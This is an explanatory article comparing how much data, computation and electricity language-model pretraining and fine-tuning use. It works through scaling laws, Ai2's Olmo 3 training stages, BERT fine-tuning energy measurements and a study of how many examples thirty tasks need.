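# Data efficiency of fine-tuning compared with pretraining in large language models, and what it implies for energy cost

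## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the units in which learning is counted

A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which amounts to tens of trillions of tokens for today's leading models, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. In fine-tuning, developers train the network further on a much smaller set of data chosen for a purpose, such as following instructions or writing database queries. Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning on instructions in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, using about 100,000 pairs of prompts and responses, or some tens of millions of tokens at a few hundred tokens a pair.

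Data efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Measured in tokens, fine-tuning is several hundred thousand times more data-efficient than pretraining. But that figure compares a network that starts from random weights with one already trained on much of the public internet, and tokens are only one of the useful measures.

### One step of training

Given the words "She moved to", a model uses its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training text already contains the token that came next, so nobody has to label it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, so a lower probability means a higher loss.

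In each training step, the program runs a batch of text through the network and computes the loss. It then works back through the layers to calculate how a small increase in each parameter would change the loss, and moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss as an average over all positions in a passage, so a passage of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 predictions to correct.

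During training, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND operations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this estimate against a detailed count for models of six sizes and found it accurate to within about 10%. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations by this estimate.

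### Adapting a base model

Pretraining produces a base model. It continues text fluently, but it may follow a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. Developers and users can adapt it to a task in three ways.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same training step as pretraining but different data. Developers collect prompts with good answers, and the program lowers the loss on the answer tokens.

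In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from written answers. A checker or another model scores each attempt, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called an episode. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a supervised example supplies information in proportion to its number of tokens, while an episode supplies about one bit, however long it runs. Post-training means all training after pretraining, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning.

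In-context learning requires no training and changes no parameters. A user puts instructions or a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model picks up the pattern as it processes them. The effect disappears with the prompt, and the results can be worse than those from fine-tuning. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) got respectable results from examples in the prompt on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and significantly better ones from fine-tuning.

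Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, so each adapted copy of a model is as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced by Hu and colleagues, freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each: W' = W + BA, usually with a constant scaling factor in front of BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With the example sizes in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, where 8 is the rank. Their product has the same shape as W, but together they hold only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in W. B starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. LoRA saves much less computation than parameters, about a third according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments. Every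 token still passes through the whole frozen network, and training skips only the part of the backward pass that would compute changes to W. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on datasets of the size usual in post-training but falls behind once the data exceed what the added parameters can hold.

### Loss as a number of bits

Examples and tokens are the easiest units to count, but they can be poor measures of how much a model learns. An example may be a single word or a worked proof of 5,000 tokens, and a model learns almost nothing from a token it already predicts with near certainty.

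Counting in bits avoids this problem, because the loss is itself a length in bits. Suppose that after "She moved to" the model gives "New" a probability of 1/8, and after "New" it gives "York" a probability of 1/2. The surprise at a token is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability, so it is 3 bits for "New" and 1 bit for "York". The total is 4 bits, an average loss of 2 bits per token. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same total, because the pair has probability 1/16 and the base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4.

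Those 4 bits are the length of an actual message. Arithmetic coding assigns every possible text its own interval between 0 and 1, as wide as the text is probable, and encodes the text as a binary number inside that interval. An interval 1/16 wide takes about four binary digits to specify. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) bounds the overhead at 2 bits for a whole output, however long. A model with a lower loss is therefore a better compressor, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that the standard way of training language models is already a search for maximum compression.

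Suppose the model is then fine-tuned on letters from New Yorkers and gives "New" a probability of 1/2. Encoding the pair now takes 2 bits instead of 4. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines excess description length, a measure of what a model absorbs from data, based on adding up such savings over a training set. Most papers use natural logarithms and report loss in nats, which can be converted to bits by dividing by 0.693.

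### The scaling law of pretraining

Each further token of pretraining buys less than the one before. Researchers describe the decline with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the final loss in nats, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, since even a perfect one cannot know which word a writer will pick. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for having trained for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. D counts fresh tokens, each seen once. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula to repeated and synthetic text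 by giving each such token a weight between 0 and 1.

Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and tokens. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion as the budget grows, and their work led to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, built to that recipe, beat Gopher, which had four times the parameters, a quarter of the data and the same computing budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimises the training loss for a given training budget. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the wider appeal of such scaling laws is that they hold over many orders of magnitude, so small runs predict the result of a large one.

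The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 have been superseded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and got a clearly different data term. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early, and the published exponent had also lost digits to rounding. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20; the new ones imply about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stays at about 20 under all three interpretations. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted the same formula to 134 configurations of their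 own.

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | Growth in D that halves the data term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 12-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 6.7-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 1.75 | 500 | 0.34 | 710 | 0.31 | 9-fold |

With the 2024 constants, a model of Chinchilla's size and data has a loss of about 1.97 nats per token (the rounded terms are 1.82, 0.08 and 0.08), or 2.85 bits. Training the same model on a hundred times more text, or 140 trillion tokens, would lower the loss by only about 0.09 bits per token, though a small change in average loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

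The formula itself has also been challenged. *Skaling* raises the sum of the two penalty terms to a further power k, which makes the value of more data depend on the size of the model. On the Meta team's own runs, this cut the error in predicting three runs larger than any in the fit from 5.17% to 0.70%. On a second, public set of runs, the improvement for extrapolation that far was slight. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k came out near 1, where the new formula reduces to the old one, so the old formula was nearly good enough for those data. Adding k also lowered E from 0.45 to 0.03 on the public runs. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data cannot distinguish a true floor from a term that is still falling slowly, and E cannot be treated as the measured entropy of human language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) goes further, arguing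 that the formula fits poorly compared with other standard methods and has no theoretical basis.

### Why the data term falls so slowly

In all of these fits, ten times as much text removes only about half of the data term, or a little more. The theory of step-by-step optimisation that Hoffmann and colleagues cite would allow an exponent b of up to one half. At that value, four times as much text would halve the term. Two recent accounts give different explanations for why the term shrinks so slowly.

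Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent of the learning curve from the statistics of language. Words in a text are correlated, but more weakly the farther apart they are. A model can use a token n places back only if that correlation stands out from chance correlations in the training sample, which shrink only as the inverse square root of the sample size. If doubling the distance halved the correlation, a model would need four times the data to use twice as much context. In the two collections they studied, the uncertainty that more context can remove falls as roughly the −0.3 power of context length, so doubling the context removes about a fifth of what is left. Combining this rate with the rate at which usable context grows with data gives a predicted exponent with no free parameters. This prediction matched the learning curves of small models they trained from scratch on children's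 stories and on Wikipedia articles.

Liu and Gore (2026) propose in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the cause is the training procedure. A language model's last operation, softmax, turns scores into probabilities. As the predictions become confident, the corrections that flow back through softmax shrink, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to about the one-third power of training time. Each pretraining step uses new text, so time and data grow together, and a limit on steps looks like a limit on data. The exponents 0.28 and 0.37 are both close to one third, whereas the language-based account predicts only 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts may be right, one early in training and the other late. They call their view a hypothesis, and it needs more testing. If they are right, pretraining needs so much text partly because gradient steps work slowly, and repeated passes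 over less text could replace some of it. If the cause is the structure of language, any learner that starts from nothing and relies on the same statistics needs a similar amount of text.

### From GPU-hours to joules

Computation and energy are the remaining units. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, and the conversion to electricity is a single multiplication:

kilowatt-hours = GPU-hours × kilowatts per processor × data-centre overhead

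The middle figure has to include the processor's share of the electricity used by the rest of its server, including the ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. The overhead is all the electricity a data centre uses, including cooling, divided by the electricity its computers use. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.

This estimate uses round figures for easy arithmetic. It assumes a processor that sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second and draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server's power, with an energy overhead factor of 1.2. Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23 pretraining operations would take about 330,000 GPU-hours and 390,000 kilowatt-hours. One pass of full fine-tuning over 30 million tokens on the same model would take 7 GPU-hours and about 8 kilowatt-hours. The energy ratio equals the ratio of token counts because a training step uses the same energy per token in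 either stage. The two ratios can differ when fine-tuning makes many passes over its data, when LoRA reduces the computation in the backward pass, or when reinforcement learning requires the model to generate thousands of attempts before it can learn from them.

The energy attributed to fine-tuning depends on whether it includes a share of the energy used to pretrain the base model. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the energy used to train a model is spread over its later uses, both fine-tuning and inference (running the finished model to produce answers). Someone who fine-tunes a base model with 8 kilowatt-hours is relying on pretraining that used tens of thousands of times as much energy.

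Pretraining, then, uses five or six orders of magnitude more tokens than fine-tuning. Is the gap as large in the information a model takes in, and in the electricity it uses? And is fine-tuning comparable to the way people learn from limited experience? Cagnetta and colleagues open their paper with an old form of that puzzle, Noam Chomsky's argument that the sentences a child hears are too few and too poor to teach a language alone. A person who learns a new card game in an evening draws on decades of experience, and a fine-tuned model draws on the trillions of tokens it was pretrained on, so anyone comparing them fairly has to decide how much of that earlier learning to count.

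## One open model followed through both stages: tokens, processor time and electricity

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is one of the few developers that publish the data and the computing time for every stage of a model's training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which Ai2 released with the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples and saved copies of the model from each stage. Ai2's newer models are smaller. Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters and, according to Ai2 (2026), matches Olmo 3 on a standard knowledge test after 49% fewer pretraining tokens. The five base models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) have at most 2.7 billion. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is the better case to follow because Ai2 also took it through a full course of reasoning training.

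### Six stages

Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. It ran on 512 GPUs for 9.5 days and then on 1,024 GPUs for 35 days. Next, Ai2 ran "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code, question answering and worked reasoning. It did this twice, with the data in a different order, and averaged the parameters of the two resulting models. A final run on 100 billion tokens trained the model to handle longer documents.

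Midtraining already resembles fine-tuning. It used less than 2% as much text as pretraining, yet raised the model's average score on a set of mathematics tests from 48.4 to 69.7. The table below includes midtraining in the base model, as Ettinger and colleagues do.

Post-training turned the base model into Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Supervised fine-tuning used 2.25 million examples containing reasoning written by other models. Ettinger and colleagues report 45.2 billion tokens for a run of two passes over these examples. This must be the total for both passes, because 256 GPUs could not have processed twice as many tokens in the 36 hours a run took. An example therefore averages about 10,000 tokens. The fine-tuned model is a weighted average of the models from two such runs.

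The model then went through preference tuning on 200,000 pairs of answers, which makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 104,869 tasks in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. Each step used 128 tasks with eight attempts at each, or 1,024 episodes. Ai2 released the model after 750 steps, then continued the run for another 21 days, to 2,300 steps, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The full run comes to 2.36 million episodes. At the average length of 14,628 tokens that Ettinger and colleagues report, the model wrote about 34 billion tokens to learn from.

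For pretraining, 512 × 9.5 × 24 plus 1,024 × 35 × 24 comes to about 977,000 GPU-hours.

| Stage | Data supplied | Tokens trained on | GPU-hours | Megawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion | 977,000 | 1,172 |
| Midtraining, two runs | 100 billion tokens | 200 billion | 37,000 | 44 |
| Long documents | 100 billion tokens | 100 billion | 25,000 | 29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, two runs | 2.25 million examples | 90 billion | 18,000 | 22 |
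| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs | at most 3 billion | 1,200 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 tasks | 34 billion, in 2.36 million episodes | 140,000 | 168 |
| All base-model stages | 5.7 trillion tokens | 5.8 trillion | 1,038,000 | 1,246 |
| All post-training | about 26 billion tokens | about 128 billion | 159,000 | 191 |

The GPU-hours include time that Ai2 lost to crashes. At the steady speed Ettinger and colleagues report, 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU, pretraining would have needed only about 780,000 GPU-hours. The first 750 steps of reinforcement learning took five days, and the table's figure for them is based on the assumption that Ai2 used 224 GPUs, as it did for the continuation.

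### From GPU-hours to kilowatt-hours

The last column multiplies GPU-hours by 1.2 kilowatt-hours, a factor based on three figures. The first is the power the GPU itself draws. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, logged the power of Ai2's H100 GPUs several times a second while they trained OLMo 2, the previous generation. The average was above 600 watts during training, against a maximum of 700, with drops to about 100 watts whenever the program saved a copy of the model.

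The second figure is each GPU's share of the power used by the rest of the server. Morrison and colleagues did not measure this and call their totals a lower bound. The table assumes a round 0.4 kilowatts per GPU, which is the least certain figure in the calculation. The third is the data centre's overhead. Ai2's Texas cluster runs at 1.1 to 1.2 and its Iowa cluster averages 1.12, and the table uses 1.2. One GPU-hour then takes (0.6 + 0.4) × 1.2 = 1.2 kilowatt-hours. Readers who prefer to count the GPUs alone can multiply the column by 0.6.

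A smaller model's training run gives a rough check on the pretraining figure. Morrison and colleagues put the GPU electricity for the final run of OLMo 2 13B, on 5.6 trillion tokens, at 230 megawatt-hours. Scaling that to 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens gives about 560 megawatt-hours. The GPU share of the table's figure is 703 megawatt-hours, and most of the difference comes from time lost to restarts.

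The calculation also assumes that a GPU draws the same power in every stage. This is nearly right for text generation. When Morrison and colleagues sent 2,400 chat prompts at once to OLMo 2 13B on a single H100, their reported energy and elapsed time imply a draw of about 625 watts, excluding overhead. The assumption fails for the 64 GPUs that updated the parameters during reinforcement learning, because they spent 75% of their time waiting for new episodes. If they drew 100 watts while waiting, reinforcement learning used about 150 megawatt-hours instead of 168.

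### Why the ratios differ

Ai2 supplied about 220 times as many tokens for the base model as for post-training. The base model took about 41 times as many arithmetic operations, but only 6.5 times as many GPU-hours and as much electricity, or about 7 times with the correction for waiting processors. The operation counts assume six operations per parameter per token, except in reinforcement learning and preference tuning, which need eight. In reinforcement learning the model first has to write each token, and in preference tuning a frozen copy of the model also reads every answer.

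All of these ratios are far below the several hundred thousand to one for a small instruction-tuning dataset. Developers now fine-tune reasoning models on billions of tokens of worked solutions, so the gap between pretraining and fine-tuning data is smaller.

Part of the drop from 220 to 41 comes from repetition. Each supervised run went through its examples twice, and Ai2 merged two runs, so 22.6 billion tokens of examples became 90 billion tokens of training. The rest comes from text the model wrote itself. A mathematics problem may be a few dozen tokens long, but the model made eight attempts at it each time it came up, writing thousands of tokens per attempt, and the average problem came up almost three times.

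The drop from 41 to 6.5 comes from how GPUs process tokens. In pretraining, a GPU processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel, and Olmo's GPUs reached 41% of their peak arithmetic speed. When a model writes, it produces tokens one after another, and the processor spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. Ettinger and colleagues measured their reinforcement learning system at 1% of peak arithmetic speed and 43% of the available memory bandwidth, even after they had made it more than three times as fast.

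The 160 GPUs that generated Olmo's episodes each produced about 95 tokens a second, counting only the episodes used in training. In pretraining, each GPU processed 1,960. Generating a token takes a third of the operations of training on one but, on these figures, about twenty times as much GPU time. This is why reinforcement learning accounts for about a quarter of the tokens in Olmo's post-training but almost nine tenths of its GPU-hours. A GPU draws about 600 watts whether it is generating or training.

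Better software can reduce that share. Ai2 first trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think by reinforcement learning in about 15 days, then rewrote parts of the system and repeated the run in 6 days with similar results. With the 72 GPUs listed for that run, this is a drop from about 26,000 GPU-hours to about 10,000.

The table leaves out the computing used to generate the reasoning in the supervised examples. That reasoning was written by models such as QwQ-32B, which is the same size as Olmo. Generating 22.6 billion tokens at 95 tokens a second per GPU would take about 65,000 GPU-hours, three and a half times as many as the fine-tuning itself. Much of the text came from collections that other groups had already published, so Ai2 did not have to do all of this computing itself.

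Two other openly documented models show how much the ratio of pretraining to post-training depends on the recipe. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports roughly 235,000 GPU-hours for pretraining and 4,000 for post-training, or 59 to 1. Measured in computing operations, the ratio was nearer 160 to 1. Post-training ran at well below 10% of peak speed, which the paper attributes to token-by-token generation, frequent synchronisation between processors and small batches. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes continuing the pretraining of an existing model for about 35,000 GPU-hours, followed by 17,205 of supervised fine-tuning and 763 of reinforcement learning. The ratio is about 2 to 1 because these figures exclude the original pretraining. By the conversion used for Olmo, the supervised stage took about 21 megawatt-hours, close to Olmo's 22.

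### Larger runs

Olmo 3 is a mid-sized model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly released model when it came out in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours and 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on the carbon intensity of the local grids. The Llama run used about 30 times the GPU-hours of Olmo's base model for about 34 times the operations, so the two runs performed a similar number of operations per GPU-hour. At 1.2 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour, the Llama run used about 37 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

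Published emissions are harder to compare than GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues point out that Meta assumed that every GPU drew full power throughout training, whereas they metered theirs. They list 420 tonnes for Llama 3.1 8B and 52 tonnes for OLMo 2 7B, which is a little smaller and was trained on about a quarter as much text. The carbon intensity of electricity also varies by location. At the intensities of Ai2's two clusters, 0.33 to 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, emissions from all the stages of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B come to about 500 tonnes. Code also makes a difference. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports Ai2's estimate that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed 2.5 times fewer GPU-hours per token than Llama 3.1 8B.

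Only outside estimates are available for frontier models. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, listed Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. To convert that to electricity, we have to guess how well the hardware was used. H100 processors would need about 340 million GPU-hours, or 410 gigawatt-hours, at the 41% of peak that Olmo reached in pretraining. At 15%, the low end of what Epoch AI assumes for pretraining at other companies, the run would take about 1,100 gigawatt-hours. Reinforcement learning pushes electricity use towards the higher figure, and some developers now use more computation for it than for pretraining.

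Epoch AI finds that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another year at that rate would bring a mid-2026 run to about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, though this is an extrapolation rather than an estimate for a particular model. Newer chips do more operations per joule, so electricity use should grow more slowly than computation, but it has still grown. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) estimated the energy use and emissions of models from the past decade and found exponential growth, even after allowing for more efficient hardware and cleaner electricity.

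### Experiments, failed runs and discarded models

Nearly all the figures so far describe runs that ended in a released model. Ai2 also fine-tuned Olmo 3 32B at four different learning rates (the step size of each update) and kept two. Ettinger and colleagues explain that developers have little theory to guide post-training, so they repeat each stage with different settings. Ai2 also had to stop and test the model between stages, which is slow for a model that writes long answers. If Ai2's whole cluster of 1,024 GPUs is counted towards whichever stage was under way, the first release took 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training. Adding the later 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs lowers the ratio of base-model to post-training GPU time to about 3.5 to 1.

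Even that leaves out the research that came before. Morrison and colleagues measured it for Ai2's earlier models, which ranged from 20 million to 13 billion parameters. Before the final runs, Ai2 made 813 development runs to choose settings and data mixtures and to predict from small models how large ones would perform. These used 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours. The final runs used 913 megawatt-hours, so development added about 50%. The 913 includes about 84 megawatt-hours for six models that Ai2 trained in full but never released, and counting those as development would raise its share. Morrison and colleagues put the total for development, final runs and hardware manufacture at 493 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2.77 million litres of water.

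If Olmo 3 32B needed development in the same proportion, that would add about 700 megawatt-hours, nearly four times the electricity used in the model's post-training. The proportion may not apply to Olmo 3, because Ai2 worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

Experiments take a larger share of the computing in other projects. *It's All Training* (2026), which trained small models entirely on machine-written text, reports using 16,044 GPU-hours, of which 6,145 went to producing the final collection of text and the rest to exploration. At companies, final runs take an even smaller share. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers with estimates of the computation in their released models. It puts final runs at 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3%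 at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%.

These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu caution that experiments leave processors idle more often than final runs do, so the shares of operations would differ. Idle processors also draw less power, so the shares of electricity would be different again. Still, the scale of the companies' hardware makes low shares plausible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, split about evenly between research and serving users. At Olmo's efficiency, all of that capacity together could have completed a run the size of Grok 4 in eight or nine days.

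### Fine-tuning on a single processor

Most people who fine-tune a model work on a much smaller scale than Ai2's post-training, training a finished model on a few thousand labelled examples for minutes or hours. In *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Wang, Na and colleagues (2023) measured the energy used by this kind of fine-tuning on BERT, a model of about 110 million parameters that Google released in 2018. BERT is tiny by current standards, but the study covers pretraining, fine-tuning and later use on the same machine.

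Wang and colleagues pretrained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia and a collection of books, using four GPUs. This took 357 hours and 368 kilowatt-hours. They then fine-tuned it on eight datasets, using one GPU each time. They estimated energy use with a program that calculates a computer's power from its components. A physical meter on the machine read 5.9% higher on average, so they raised all the program's readings by that amount.

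Fine-tuning on the smallest dataset, about 6,000 sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, took 59 seconds and 0.008 kilowatt-hours. The largest, with 433,000 pairs, took just under two hours and 0.94 kilowatt-hours. Pretraining therefore used as much electricity as about 45,000 runs on the small set or about 400 on the large one. The number of examples was a poor predictor of energy use, but the number of tokens was a good one if it included the blank tokens that pad short sentences to the length of the longest in their batch.

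The team also measured inference, running one example at a time. Classifying a thousand film reviews took about 0.85 watt-hours, so classifying some 178,000 would use as much electricity as the fine-tuning run for that task. For the shortest texts, fine-tuning used less energy per example than inference, because it processed examples in batches and inference did not.

Wang and colleagues make no claims about much larger models. Still, the dependence on tokens suggests how much processor time and electricity a small fine-tuning job on Olmo 3 32B would use. At Olmo's pretraining speed, a single pass over 30 million tokens would take a little over four GPU-hours and about 5 kilowatt-hours, or 1/240,000 of the electricity used to produce the base model. Ai2's own post-training used about 15% as much electricity as producing the base model.

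## Thirty tasks fine-tuned on 50 to 5,000 examples

The electricity a small fine-tuning job uses depends on the number of tokens in it, and therefore on how many examples the task needs, which varies a great deal from task to task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks, ranging from sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories to judging whether an argument is logically valid. They trained all 8 billion parameters on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 randomly chosen examples of each task.

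Before fine-tuning, the median accuracy across the tasks was 49%. Fifty examples raised it to 67%, 500 to 82% and 5,000 to 94%. Increasing to 10,000 added only 0.3 points on average. Individual tasks differed widely from the median. Accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it barely moved with small training sets and then rose steeply. Most curves flattened before 2,500 to 5,000 examples.

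### Data efficiency as an area

Je and Raffel turn each curve into a single number. They rescale accuracy so that 0 is the model's score before fine-tuning and 1 is the best attainable score, which they take to be the human-level score or the model's own best, whichever is higher. If f(n) is the rescaled accuracy after n examples and N is the limit of 5,000, data efficiency is the area under the curve (AUC):

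AUC = (1/N) × the sum of f(n) from n = 0 to n = N

An area near 1 means that a few examples are enough. An area near 0 means that the model gains little until late.

In their experiments, Je and Raffel measured the area with the number of examples on a base-2 logarithmic scale, because accuracy changes most at small sizes. Going from 50 to 100 examples therefore covers as much of the axis as going from 2,500 to 5,000, whereas the formula as written gives every example the same weight.

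The areas range from 0.165 for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) to 0.770 for Temporal Sequences (deduction from a series of timed events). BoolQ's low figure means less than it seems to, because the model already answered 85% of the questions correctly and could reach only 90%. The whole curve therefore covers five percentage points, and repeat runs with other random samples typically changed accuracy by two or three.

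Accuracy before fine-tuning poorly predicts the area (the rank correlation is −0.31). Before fine-tuning, Llama got 11% on Circa, which asks what an indirect answer to a question means, and 20% on a test of tracking objects as people swap them, but the areas were 0.671 and 0.256. Some of the quick gains probably come from learning how to phrase the answer, since Je and Raffel counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the model began at 26%, while random guessing between the two possible answers would get about 50%.

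### From an area to a number of examples

To estimate how many examples a task needs, Je and Raffel replace its measured curve with a simple one that has the same area:

f(n) = n^p, with p = (1 − AUC)/AUC

Here n is the position on the logarithmic axis, from 0 to 1. The area under n^p between 0 and 1 is 1/(p + 1), and setting that equal to the AUC gives the formula for p.

On Formal Fallacies, a test of logical validity, accuracy rose from 48% to 99% and the area is 0.245, so the exponent p is 0.755/0.245 = 3.08. Fifty examples lie at log 50/log 5,000 = 0.459 on the axis, and 0.459^3.08 is 0.09. The curve therefore puts the model 9% of the way from 48% to 99% after 50 examples, at about 53%. Omitting the logarithms and using 50/5,000 = 0.01 would wrongly put it less than a millionth of the way.

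| | Temporal Sequences | Formal Fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | 25% to 100% | 48% to 99% |
| Area | 0.770 | 0.245 |
| p | 0.30 | 3.08 |
| Share of the gain after 50 examples | 79% | 9% |
| Share of the gain after 500 examples | 91% | 38% |
| Examples needed for 90% of the gain | about 400 | about 3,800 |

The fitted curve underestimates performance on the easy task, Temporal Sequences. It gives 79% at 50 examples, but the model had evidently mastered the task at that point. Je and Raffel trained no model on fewer than 50 examples, a range that makes up 46% of the logarithmic axis. If we join their measurements with straight lines, a task fully mastered at 50 examples gets an area of 1 − 0.459/2 = 0.770, which is exactly the figure for Temporal Sequences. This is also the highest area any of the 30 tasks could have reached.

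### Predicting the area from 32 labelled examples

Measuring an area takes thousands of labelled examples, which someone planning a fine-tuning job wants to avoid. Je and Raffel predict the area from 32 labelled examples. They run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples, keep the 10% where the model's own answers had the lowest probability, and label 32 of those. For each one they compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss on that example fastest. A training step moves the parameters the opposite way. They then compute the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The predictor is the median cosine over all 496 pairs.

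When the gradients agree, a training step that corrects one example also helps with the others, so the model needs only a few examples. When they conflict, the model learns something different from each example. The same calculation predicted much less well with randomly chosen examples than with low-confidence ones.

For Llama, the fitted line is AUC = 0.31 + 0.545 × the median cosine. Je and Raffel tested it on each task after fitting it to the other 29. The rank correlation between the predictor and the true AUC was 0.675, and the predicted AUC was off by 0.086 on average. A baseline that assumes no improvement before 5,000 examples had an error of 0.391.

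An error of 0.086 in the area still leaves a wide range in the number of examples needed. The bank-question task has an area of 0.434, which by the formula means about 1,300 examples for 80% of the gain. If the area were 0.086 higher, the task would need about 800 examples, and if it were 0.086 lower, about 1,900. The estimate still saves work. To reach 90% of the attainable gain, people who followed it would label about 700 unnecessary examples on average and train one extra time, while people who labelled all 5,000 at the start would label about 2,600 unnecessary examples.

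The line has to be refitted for each model, and the correlation was weaker for Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The method also fails on tasks where 5,000 examples are not enough. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance questions, the model stayed below about 75% of human level even after 10,000 examples. Both tests depend on knowing many separate facts.

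### A thousand examples for a general assistant

Earlier research had tested how few examples a chatbot needs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 from internet forums and how-to articles and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They preferred LIMA to Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and rated it equal to or better than the April 2023 version of GPT-4 on 43% of prompts.

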